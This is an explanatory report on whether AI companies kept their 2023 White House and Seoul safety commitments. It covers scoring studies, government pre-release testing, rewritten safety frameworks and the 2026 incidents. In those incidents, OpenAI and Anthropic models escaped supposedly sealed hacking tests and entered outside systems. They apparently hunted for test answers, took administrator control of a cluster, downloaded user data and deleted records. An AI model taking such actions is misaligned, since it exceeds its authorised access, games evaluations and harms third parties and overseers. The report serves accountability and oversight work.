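A company could score zero without breaking a promise. Only the promise on public reports required companies to publish anything about their conduct, and some companies may not be free to disclose what they shared with a government or a competitor.

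The 224 zeros in the table fall into groups that deserve different treatment:

- 40 are for public reports. These are broken promises, if the model was one that the commitments covered.
- 26 are for rewards and for marking AI content. Silence is fairly strong evidence here too, because a secret bounty attracts no reports and outsiders can look for marks in a company's products.
- 158 are for the other five promises, and the right verdict for most of them is "cannot be told".

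The study can therefore support a claim that companies broke their word in at most about 30% of the cases in which they scored zero. It gives much stronger support to the complaint that the public can't tell whether they did. Secrecy is easiest to justify for model weights, but the researchers rightly note that at least one developer had published enough to pass each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

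A score of one also has limits, because it is based on the company's own statements and does not measure quality. OpenAI got the point for internal red-teaming, but a company would have got it whether it tested a model for a week or for six months.

The scores also don't show whether the pledge changed anything. The standard search question covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed. Some of the evidence is even older. Salesforce received a passing score on protecting children for its role in a technology task force, based on a source from 2019, four years before it signed.

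### What reporters found in 2024

MIT Technology Review had looked at the same commitments on their first anniversary, using evidence that the study's rule excluded. For *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024), it asked the first seven signatories what they had done. Six answered, and Inflection declined to comment. Its founder, Mustafa Suleyman, had by then left to lead Microsoft's AI work.

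The replies showed more red-teaming and watermarking, but much less progress on openness and accountability. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, who reviewed them for the magazine, saw some good practices in companies' own products but thought they fell far short of good governance. The study's results largely agree. Companies got more credit for public reports in the study than in the magazine, mostly because the study included indicators that nearly every company passes.

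The two assessments are not entirely independent, because Rishi Bommasani, one of the four researchers behind the study, also reviewed the companies' replies for MIT Technology Review. He doubted that the pledge had caused the improvements, since the companies might have made them anyway. Those replies are also only the companies' own statements, though they can cover things the companies never put on their websites.

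*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, from the AI news site Transformer, drew on outside critics and was harsher. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, said that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often in a weak form. For example, the bounty programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He thought this arguably complied because the promise was so loosely worded.

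Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models, which would breach the commitment. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for the same promise. OpenAI may have widened its programme between July 2024, when Stein-Perlman's article appeared, and December, or Wang and colleagues may have interpreted the promise more generously. The two sources mostly agree on testing for self-replication. Stein-Perlman found no sign that Microsoft or Meta did it, and Wang and colleagues gave neither company the point for covering all the listed risks. Meta told Transformer that it did not test specifically for self-replication but did test whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which might be an early sign that they could self-replicate.

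The most serious allegation concerned OpenAI's testing of its GPT-4o model. Transformer cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed the internal tests in one week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A whistleblower told the Post that "we basically failed at the process". This is one insider's account, but it bears directly on the first promise, and the study excluded it because it came from the press. Even if the study had allowed press reports, a yes-or-no indicator for internal red-teaming could not have reflected the allegation, since OpenAI did run tests.

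Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy advocacy group, said the companies had put together "the trappings" of responsible development without much follow-through. He added that outsiders did not know what companies tested for or what they found. Amazon's Shannon Kellogg said the commitments had served as a foundation for work with governments around the world. Several people who spoke to Transformer also thought the commitments were a good first step, because they were quicker and more flexible than a law.

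### How to write a better pledge

Wang and colleagues end with three recommendations to governments. The first is to make commitments precise by stating the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. The 2023 commitments include red-teaming but do not specify how much is enough. However, a company may refuse to sign a precise commitment when it would sign a vague one.

They also want governments to tailor commitments to each company. A firm that largely does not build models has few weights to protect, so the public learns nothing from its promise to guard them. The White House did better in September 2024, when it announced pledges against the use of AI to create and spread sexual images of people without their consent. Those pledges gave Meta and Microsoft different duties based on the services they run.

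Their last recommendation is that the public should be able to verify a commitment. For example, six months after signing, a company could publish a report on what it did to keep each promise and what it would not have done otherwise. Anthropic already had a web page that listed its voluntary commitments and matched them to its actions. The researchers praised the page without endorsing everything on it.

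This would have replaced many of the 158 uninformative zeros with something outsiders could judge. It would work only if somebody set common rules for the reports, because companies can be generous when they assess themselves. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing documents about its models' abilities and limits, but the study counted only information that a company shared beyond what it had already made public. Salesforce counted its bug bounty towards the promise on finding flaws, but did not say whether the bounty covered its AI systems.

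The scores describe companies' documents and flagship models as of December 2024, so a company that has since published its security practices would still appear with a zero. Nobody seems to have scored the same eight commitments again. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has graded companies more recently, but on different criteria. No company got above a C+ in its July 2026 round, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

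## How the companies have acted on the 2023 commitments since 2025

The 2024 scores measured what companies had written about themselves. Since then, a disputed product launch and a series of break-ins by AI agents have given outsiders some conduct to judge. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. These events concern four of the eight commitments: red-teaming, public reports, information sharing and the protection of model weights.

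It seems fair to treat the commitments as still in force, though this is arguable. The companies meant them to last only until regulation arrived, and the White House document linked them to new American legislation, which Congress has not passed. A company could argue that state and European laws have replaced its pledge. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish a safety report with each new frontier model, and the European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties.

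The scope clause limits three of the four commitments, all except information sharing. It covers every flagship model released since 2025 if the frontier is fixed at July 2023, but only models that outperform every rival at release if the frontier moves.

| Commitment | Models covered | Verdict since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Major public releases above the frontier | Kept by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, partly on their own word; cannot be told for most others |
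| Public reports | Significant public releases above the frontier | Partly kept by Google for Gemini 2.5 Pro and, if the clause covered the model, by OpenAI for GPT-4.1 |
| Information sharing | No limit | Kept by OpenAI and Anthropic as worded; cannot be told for most others |
| Protecting model weights | Unreleased models above the frontier | Cannot be told |

### Government testing before release

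The red-teaming commitment calls for outside testers but doesn't require companies to let a government test anything. Allowing government testing therefore goes beyond what the companies promised, and refusing it doesn't break the commitment.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests AI models for the US government as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and published their findings.

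On 5 May 2026 the center added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies with which it had testing agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the center had done more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part, which is true only if Meta and Amazon don't count as major frontier developers, since neither was among the five companies named. By then, four of the 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments had an agreement. The fifth company with an agreement, xAI, never signed the commitments.

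Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models from several of the same companies. The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but the memoranda are not legally binding.

The American agreements also depend heavily on the companies' goodwill. NIST's announcement sets no minimum period for testing and does not require a company to delay a launch if the testers find something alarming. The agreements cover testing both before and after release, and NIST did not say how many of the 40 evaluations were of each kind. Some testing takes place in classified settings, which is reasonable when the subject is weapons or hacking, but it means the public usually can't learn which models the center tested, for how long, or what changed as a result.

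Testing itself caused harm in 2026. To measure what a model can do, testers often need a version without its usual safeguards, and NIST says developers frequently supply one. In August the British institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a hacking test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents in tests built by a private contractor. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. It resumed them after asking testers to follow practices that include checking that the test environment is sealed, telling the model which systems are off limits, and watching each run as it happens. These conditions are sensible. The pause also shows that outside testers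 have access only as long as the developer allows it.

Red-teaming can also miss dangerous behavior. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had not shown how badly Mythos 5 could behave. The company then built a simulated version of the worst incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%.

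None of this breaks the red-teaming commitment, which requires companies to give certain dangers "significant attention" but not to catch every problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all used outside testers on their main models. There is too little public evidence to judge most other signatories, and many of their models would be exempt if the frontier is taken to move as newer models come out.

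### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late report

The companies also promised to publish a report for every significant public release within scope. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, without such a report. Google published a six-page model card (a document on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests) on 16 April, after people had been using the model for 22 days with no published account of its risks.

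The scope clause probably doesn't exempt Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model debuted at the top of a popular leaderboard on which users compare chatbots' answers, so it was probably above the frontier even if the frontier is taken to advance with each new model.

Google replied that the release was experimental and meant to gather feedback. It said it had tested the model for safety, including by trying to make it misbehave, and would publish the documentation once the model was generally available. The experimental label matters less to the commitment, which concerns "public releases", than to business customers, who expect a finished product to be stable and supported. Paying subscribers could use the model from the first day, and free users could within a week.

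Google partly kept the promise. Its better defence is that the commitment sets no deadline, so a report published in April, followed by a much fuller one in June, could count as meeting it. But the commitment's stated purpose is to help users understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use, and the first report came three weeks after people had begun using the system.

The dispute resumed that August, when 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments with the same release. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments and that the British institute had been among the model's testers. Google did not say in that reply when the institute had run its tests, which was much of what the critics wanted to know.

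OpenAI made a different argument in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, its usual safety report. It said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get one. Stronger models were already on sale, so OpenAI was right if the frontier moves as models improve. But GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4, which the scope clause names as an example of the frontier, so OpenAI was wrong by the standard of July 2023. It later put some of the model's results on a public page of safety scores, which partly kept the promise if the clause covered GPT-4.1. The text doesn't settle whether it did, and that is a good reason to write such clauses with a date or a named benchmark.

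Practice differs a lot between companies. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's index found that only three of seven developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantial testing for dangers that could cause large-scale harm. Of the other four, only Meta had signed the 2023 commitments. Anthropic now publishes periodic risk reports as well as a system card for each major model, and says it is setting up a regular process to report what it learns about its models' behaviour between releases. In September 2026, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, with six cases. These measures go beyond the 2023 wording, which requires only one report per release.

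### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models got out of an environment that was supposed to be closed and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They seem to have been looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released, and a more capable unreleased model. The company's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributed the incident mainly to the second, an internal research model that the company never intended to release.

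The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its contractor, Irregular, had left a connection open. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, that it had missed in its first search.

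OpenAI's own review then found a case in Australia. In June, OpenAI had asked an internal model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. When the model could not get the figure from public pages, it entered the non-public part of a Medicare statistics service run by Services Australia, a government agency, where it read internal files and credentials and wrote files, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached anyone's medical records. The review also identified activity at three other Australian public bodies, some of it apparently limited to public data.

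| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When it told those affected | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 9–13 July 2026 | 19–20 July | 21 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
| Services Australia (OpenAI) | From 18 June 2026 | Mid-August | 10 September | 23 September, by the Australian prime minister |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April 2026 | 23–24 July | From 27 July | 30 July, by Anthropic |
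| A fourth case (Anthropic) | January 2026 | August | Before publication | After August, by Anthropic |

*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited until five days after Hugging Face had made the attack public to confirm its part in it. By OpenAI's account, however, it connected its models to the attack only on 20 July and told Hugging Face the next day. The worse delay came earlier. One OpenAI team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the attack, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant, and the tests resumed. Because the information did not pass between OpenAI's own teams, it could not be shared with other companies or governments.

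### The 84 days in Australia

The Australian case drew the most anger. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from the first intrusion on 18 June to OpenAI's email on 10 September. For roughly the first eight weeks, OpenAI did not know what its model had done, so it is accountable for the delay of about four weeks after it found out. Anthropic contacted the organisations three days after finding its first three cases.

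OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then sent the news to a general public mailbox that attracted hoaxes and that Services Australia checked once a day. The agency took another five days to alert the country's cyber security centre. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable. On 29 September OpenAI apologised and conceded it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

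A victim gains more from an early, incomplete warning than from a late, accurate one, because it can change its passwords at once. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure, the two it had been able to reach had not noticed anything. Checking first can prevent errors, however, and Anthropic, which went public within a week of finding its cases, later had to correct itself. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had been told that everything around them was simulated. After a longer study, it concluded that Mythos 5 had disregarded strong evidence that it was on the real internet, and that the company had relied too heavily on what its models said they believed. Anthropic had also reported in July that one model had gained access to a database, and it later added that the model had downloaded user data in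 bulk and deleted records.

The number of organisations OpenAI had notified about its AI agents grew to more than 100 by 26 September, according to Zahn, in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, reported the company's caveat that a notice did not necessarily mean a security incident. OpenAI's agents had used public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau in ways the company had not expected. The research lab Transluce, working independently, found signs that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack a Department of Education website. It also found suspicious activity on other government sites that it could not clearly trace to any company, so the companies' own disclosures may be incomplete.

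### Did they share the information they promised to share?

The companies promised only to "work toward" sharing information about risks and dangerous capabilities, and to set up or join a forum for doing so. By that standard, OpenAI and Anthropic did fairly well. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that European Commission officials said both companies had told them about the July incidents before going public. OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to find its own cases within three days, a clear example of useful sharing, and Anthropic used OpenAI's published details to design new tests.

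Companies did not always share details of incidents willingly. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that executives at other AI companies were demanding more information about the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The report came out on 26 August, 36 days after the first disclosure, together with an independent investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, with access to transcripts and staff.

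The Australian delay does not break the commitment either, though it comes closer. Services Australia is part of a government, and the matter plainly concerned a dangerous capability. But "work toward" has no deadline, and the White House text named only the US government among those the companies would engage with. Also, probably no one in 2023 read the phrase "attempts to circumvent safeguards" as covering a company's own models as well as its users. OpenAI and Anthropic kept this promise as worded. The other signatories have disclosed no comparable incidents, and outsiders can't tell whether they had none or didn't look.

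European law requires more. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* explains that Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. The Commission sent each company two requests for information and received the replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, though a spokesperson would confirm only the requests. The act exempts some research activity, which is a difficulty because both sets of incidents began in internal tests. The people Bloomberg spoke to thought the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk. The fine could reach 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

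### Harms that no commitment covered

The 2023 commitments mostly address dangers that begin when a company releases a model. The commitments on red-teaming and public reports apply to public releases. Neither the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face nor the one in the Australian incident was ever going to be released publicly, so OpenAI could have kept both commitments in full and still caused both incidents.

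Anthropic's case is stranger because its four incidents happened while it was doing what it had pledged to do. Companies had promised to test for dangers including hacking ability, and all four incidents took place in hacking tests of a kind that Anthropic regularly runs before a release. The incidents harmed organisations that had no part in the tests. No commitment required a company to contain its tests, check its contractors' work or compensate anyone.

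None of the commitments required a company to notify victims whose systems its model had entered. The 2023 text provides for sharing information with governments and other companies as partners in managing risk, but contains nothing about victims such as a hospital, a statistics office or a small firm. The companies that notified those affected did so under their own policies or separate laws. OpenAI judged that one of the four Australian cases fell below its policy's threshold for disclosure because the model's activity looked like ordinary public access.

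OpenAI's customers were also harmed, though less seriously. The Indian Express article *From Australia's Medicare to US government websites* reported that agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users to other websites. OpenAI said the users had agreed to let it train models on their data, but that is not the same as agreeing to publication. The closest commitment, a general one to "advancing privacy", is too vague for the leak to count as a breach.

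The 2026 accord, signed a few days after the last of these disclosures, includes a promise to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

### Are the model weights any safer?

Unlike the promises about releases, the commitment on model weights covers unreleased models. The scope clause still limits it to models more powerful than the industry frontier. OpenAI's internal model was above the frontier of July 2023, but whether it was ahead of every rival in July 2026 is unknown outside a few companies.

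In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed five levels of security for model weights, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. The 2023 commitments do not require signatories to reach any of them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a security standard that it had written itself, and it decided for itself when it had met that standard. The standard was designed mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, not states that specifically target the company.

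No signatory appears to have published an outside audit of how it protects its model weights. Many technology companies hold general security certificates, but these cover things like access controls and record-keeping and don't grade the protection of weights.

No theft of a signatory's unreleased weights appears to be publicly known. This is only weak evidence that the weights are secure, because a thief who copies them leaves the originals in place, so the owner may not notice, and an owner who does notice may have reasons to keep quiet. The closest public case involved a former Google engineer, whom US prosecutors charged in 2024 with taking hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computing systems. The alleged copying predated the pledge and concerned hardware and software rather than weights, so the case is a poor test of the promise.

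The changes companies made in 2026 are better evidence. In April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to tighten its defences. It reassigned about 150 product engineers, paused most new features and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also cut the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, as the commitment requires. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these changes, but the cuts suggest that, nearly three years after the pledge, some accounts still had access they did not need.

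OpenAI's record is more troubling. During the July incidents its agents gained full administrator control of one of its internal research clusters, and the alert that exposed them came on 19 July, more than two months after agents began misusing the company's systems. This raises doubts about how well OpenAI could detect an intruder already inside, though control of one cluster does not prove that the weights were within reach. The company has reported no loss of weights, and it has since locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and tightened access to others. The 2023 text's reference to insiders presumably meant disloyal employees, but an agent working with stolen credentials poses much the same problem.

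The verdict on protecting model weights is "cannot be told" for every signatory, though the July incident counts against OpenAI. An outside auditor could reduce this uncertainty without helping thieves, for example by publishing how many people and programs at each company can access the weights and whether that number is rising or falling.

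## Safety pledges that were rewritten, removed or dropped

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each write their own safety framework and can revise it whenever they like. Anyone who compares their conduct only with the current text will therefore nearly always conclude that they have kept their word. For example, if a company promised in 2023 to stop training any model it could not make safe, deleted that promise in 2026 and trained such a model a month later, it would not have violated the 2026 version.

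When a company rewrites a pledge, the timing matters as well as the wording, because the company gains most from weakening a requirement just before it has to meet it. In May 2025, Anthropic loosened a security standard that it was about to have to meet. Version 2.2 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 14 May, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4. The new version removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the model's security standard had to withstand. Anthropic published a marked-up comparison with the previous version, so anybody could see the change.

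### The 2023 commitments after the election

The signatories had meant the 2023 commitments to last until regulation replaced them, but the government that had asked for them left office first. Between Trump's election in November 2024 and his return to the White House, a reporter asked all 16 signatories whether they would stand by the commitments. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* gives the replies:

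| Reply | Companies |
|---|---|
| Would keep the commitments, or had not changed position | Inflection, Nvidia, Scale AI |
| Answered without saying whether they would keep them | Amazon, IBM, OpenAI, Salesforce |
| Declined to comment | Anthropic, Microsoft |
| No reply reported | Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Google, Meta, Palantir, Stability AI |

No company withdrew, but only three of the 16 reaffirmed the commitments, none of them a leading developer of frontier models. OpenAI pointed to posts in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, congratulated Trump. In its answer, IBM criticized mandatory outside audits and "discussions of existential risk that aren't grounded in science or reality". The companies that said nothing may only have wanted to avoid praising Biden's policy just before Trump took office.

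Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals told FedScoop that companies were unlikely to stop investing in most of what they had promised. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution expected them to face less federal pressure. Both could be right, because the companies had their own reasons to do much of this work, but whether they published an account of it depended more on someone asking.

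Around the start of March 2025, Anthropic deleted the 2023 commitments, apparently without notice, from the web page that Wang and colleagues had praised for matching promises to actions. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, spotted the change, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. A separate White House pledge against AI-made sexual abuse images stayed on the page.

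Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, then said that the company still intended to honour the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the page still reflected the company's progress on them, and that Anthropic would add a section to make this clear. The promise did not change, and anyone could still read the White House text. But Anthropic had removed the easiest way to compare that text with its actions, and it explained the removal only after an outsider had noticed. Anthropic now links to archived copies of the page, one for each half-year since January 2025, which makes a quiet deletion easier to detect.

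### What companies promised at Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Seoul commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which the signatories also affirm eight "current best practices". These are the eight White House commitments of 2023 in slightly different words, without the clause that ends them when regulation arrives. Nine companies signed both documents, so the Seoul text would still bind them if the 2023 one lapsed. Elon Musk's xAI, which had not signed the 2023 commitments, affirmed the same practices at Seoul.

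The new part was a pledge to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, describe the safeguards that would keep risks below them, and lay out what the company would do if a model crossed one. The signatories also promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

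A passage near the top of the text weakens this promise to stop. It lets signatories change their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)", and the promise is in paragraph IV. Read literally, the text lets a company drop the promise as long as it publicly explains the change and its reasons.

The deadline was easy to check, because a framework is either public or it isn't.

| What the signatory did | Companies | Verdict |
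|---|---|---|
| Had a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Kept |
| Published one between Seoul and Paris | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver | Kept |
| Published a draft at the deadline and a final version in August 2025 | xAI | Partly kept |
| Had published none by June 2026 | Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Broken |
| Does not appear to have published one | IBM, Inflection, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute | Apparently broken |

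The second row is some of the best evidence that a voluntary pledge changed what companies did. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 all released their first frameworks in February 2025, in the days before the Paris summit or as it opened. That timing is hard to explain without the deadline. The 2021 spending pledges produced nothing similar, because no company had promised to publish a document by a set date. The first row is different because its three companies had frameworks before they signed.

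Several of the companies that met the deadline kept only part of the promise. SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies risk management, scored twelve published frameworks in 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and combining the best parts of all twelve would have scored only 52%. SaferAI found that almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept. This is a problem under the Seoul text too, which requires that it be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

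### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated each model's risk in several areas after the company had applied its safeguards. OpenAI could release only models rated medium or lower. In April 2025, the company replaced the framework with a version that sets out the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a "high" or "critical" level of capability. It also stopped tracking persuasion as one of the severe dangers.

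The new version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI may do this only if the change doesn't raise the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI acknowledges it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI does not appear to have announced that it has used the clause.

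These conditions are meaningful, but they tie OpenAI's minimum safeguards to the conduct of its least careful rival. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI and two competitors all score 8. A fourth company then releases a dangerous model whose safeguards score 3. If the other three have clauses like OpenAI's, each may drop to 4 and still be more protective than the newcomer. The requirement that overall risk not rise should prevent much of this, but each company would judge that for itself, probably against the harm the newcomer's model already makes possible.

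OpenAI published the new clause and put it into effect before needing to use it. The company argued that holding back alone achieves little once a dangerous system is available elsewhere. The clause still weakened the pledge, because the earlier limit did not depend on what anyone else did.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, the month of the White House commitments, OpenAI set up a team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than humans. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years. Computing power is the scarcest resource in AI research, so this was a large commitment by industry standards.

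The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had been "struggling for compute". Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, reported that month that the team had never come close to getting its 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

The pledge was also less generous than it sounded, because the words "secured to date" limited it to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units of capacity then and doubled it every year, the pledged 20 units would be 2.5% of the 800 units it would have in the fourth year.

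OpenAI never published a figure for what the team received. The four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI could argue that alignment research by its other teams counts. But it made the promise to a specific team that no longer exists, and according to the insiders, it was not keeping the promise while the team existed. If they are right, OpenAI broke the pledge and then dropped it without saying so.

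### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, defining capability levels and the protections each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The promise did not depend on what competitors did, and no other large developer had made such a clear promise to stop.

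Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Firstpost reported that the company had confirmed the change. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old rule as a binary trigger and the new one as a more flexible set of responses.

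Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts in its place a roadmap of safety goals and recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic now separates from what it will do alone. The most important replacement is a series of risk reports, published every three to six months, in which the company explains why it decided to keep developing and releasing its models. Outside reviewers examine some of these reports, and a third party checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic has followed its procedures. The Future of Life Institute counts the yearly check as an improvement, and most competitors have nothing like it.

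In the reports, Anthropic may also weigh its risks against those its competitors already create. Suppose that existing AI models create a 5% chance of a catastrophic attack in a given year, and that a new Anthropic model would raise it to 5.5%. Anthropic could not release the model under a fixed rule against contributing to any risk above 1%. A comparison with competitors would focus on the extra half a percentage point, which might seem acceptable given the model's benefits. But if five companies in turn each add half a point this way, the risk rises to 7.5%. When such a comparison plays a major role in a decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must both approve.

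Anthropic gave its reasons the same day. It had hoped the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, but it had not. It said governments now cared more about competitiveness than safety. It also argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

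That argument may well be correct, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, when it also had competitors who might not stop. Since then, it had seen most of them copy the idea of a framework without the promise to pause, and Congress had passed no law. Its hopes did come true in part, as GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

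The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, though he thought it better to break them officially than to break them silently later or change the policy just before a release. Anthropic did well on openness because it announced the change, although its website offers marked-up comparisons for the smaller updates that followed but not for version 3.0. The verdict is "rewritten or withdrawn", and the new policy sets a lower bar. The change is probably compatible with the Seoul commitments, since Anthropic explained it in public.

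### Google and Meta

Google DeepMind's promise was looser from the start. Under its first framework, from May 2024, if a model approached a dangerous level before the safeguards were ready, the company would either put further development or deployment on hold or apply additional protocols, so it never quite promised to pause. In February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, Google added that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, arguing that some safeguards do little for society unless the whole industry uses them.

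In its February 2025 framework, Meta said it would stop developing any model that posed a critical risk the company could not reduce. The April 2026 version leaves release decisions to the chief AI officer or a senior colleague, who can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. The Future of Life Institute reports that its reviewers thought Meta had weakened its commitment to pausing, and that the framework gives the board no specific power over deployment.

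| Company | Earlier promise | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Release only models rated medium risk or lower after safeguards (December 2023) | May adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system with weaker safeguards (April 2025) |
| Google | Hold back, or add protocols, if safeguards are not ready (May 2024) | Adoption may depend on what other developers do (February 2025) |
| Meta | Stop development if a critical risk cannot be reduced (February 2025) | Senior executives decide on tests, safeguards and release (April 2026) |
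| Anthropic | Pause if protections are not ready (September 2023) | Weigh risks, benefits and competitors' conduct in regular reports (February 2026) |

Google and Meta strengthened other parts of their frameworks. Google's now covers models that manipulate people, models that might resist human control, and some uses inside the company. Meta added loss of control to its list of dangers and promised a report with each major release. The change for the worse in each framework concerns one sentence, about what happens when the safeguards are not good enough.

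### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's index has tracked these changes most systematically. The July 2026 edition covered nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades into a score, where 4 is an A and 2 is a C.

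| Company | Overall grade | Score, July 2026 | Score, July 2025 | Grade for safety framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
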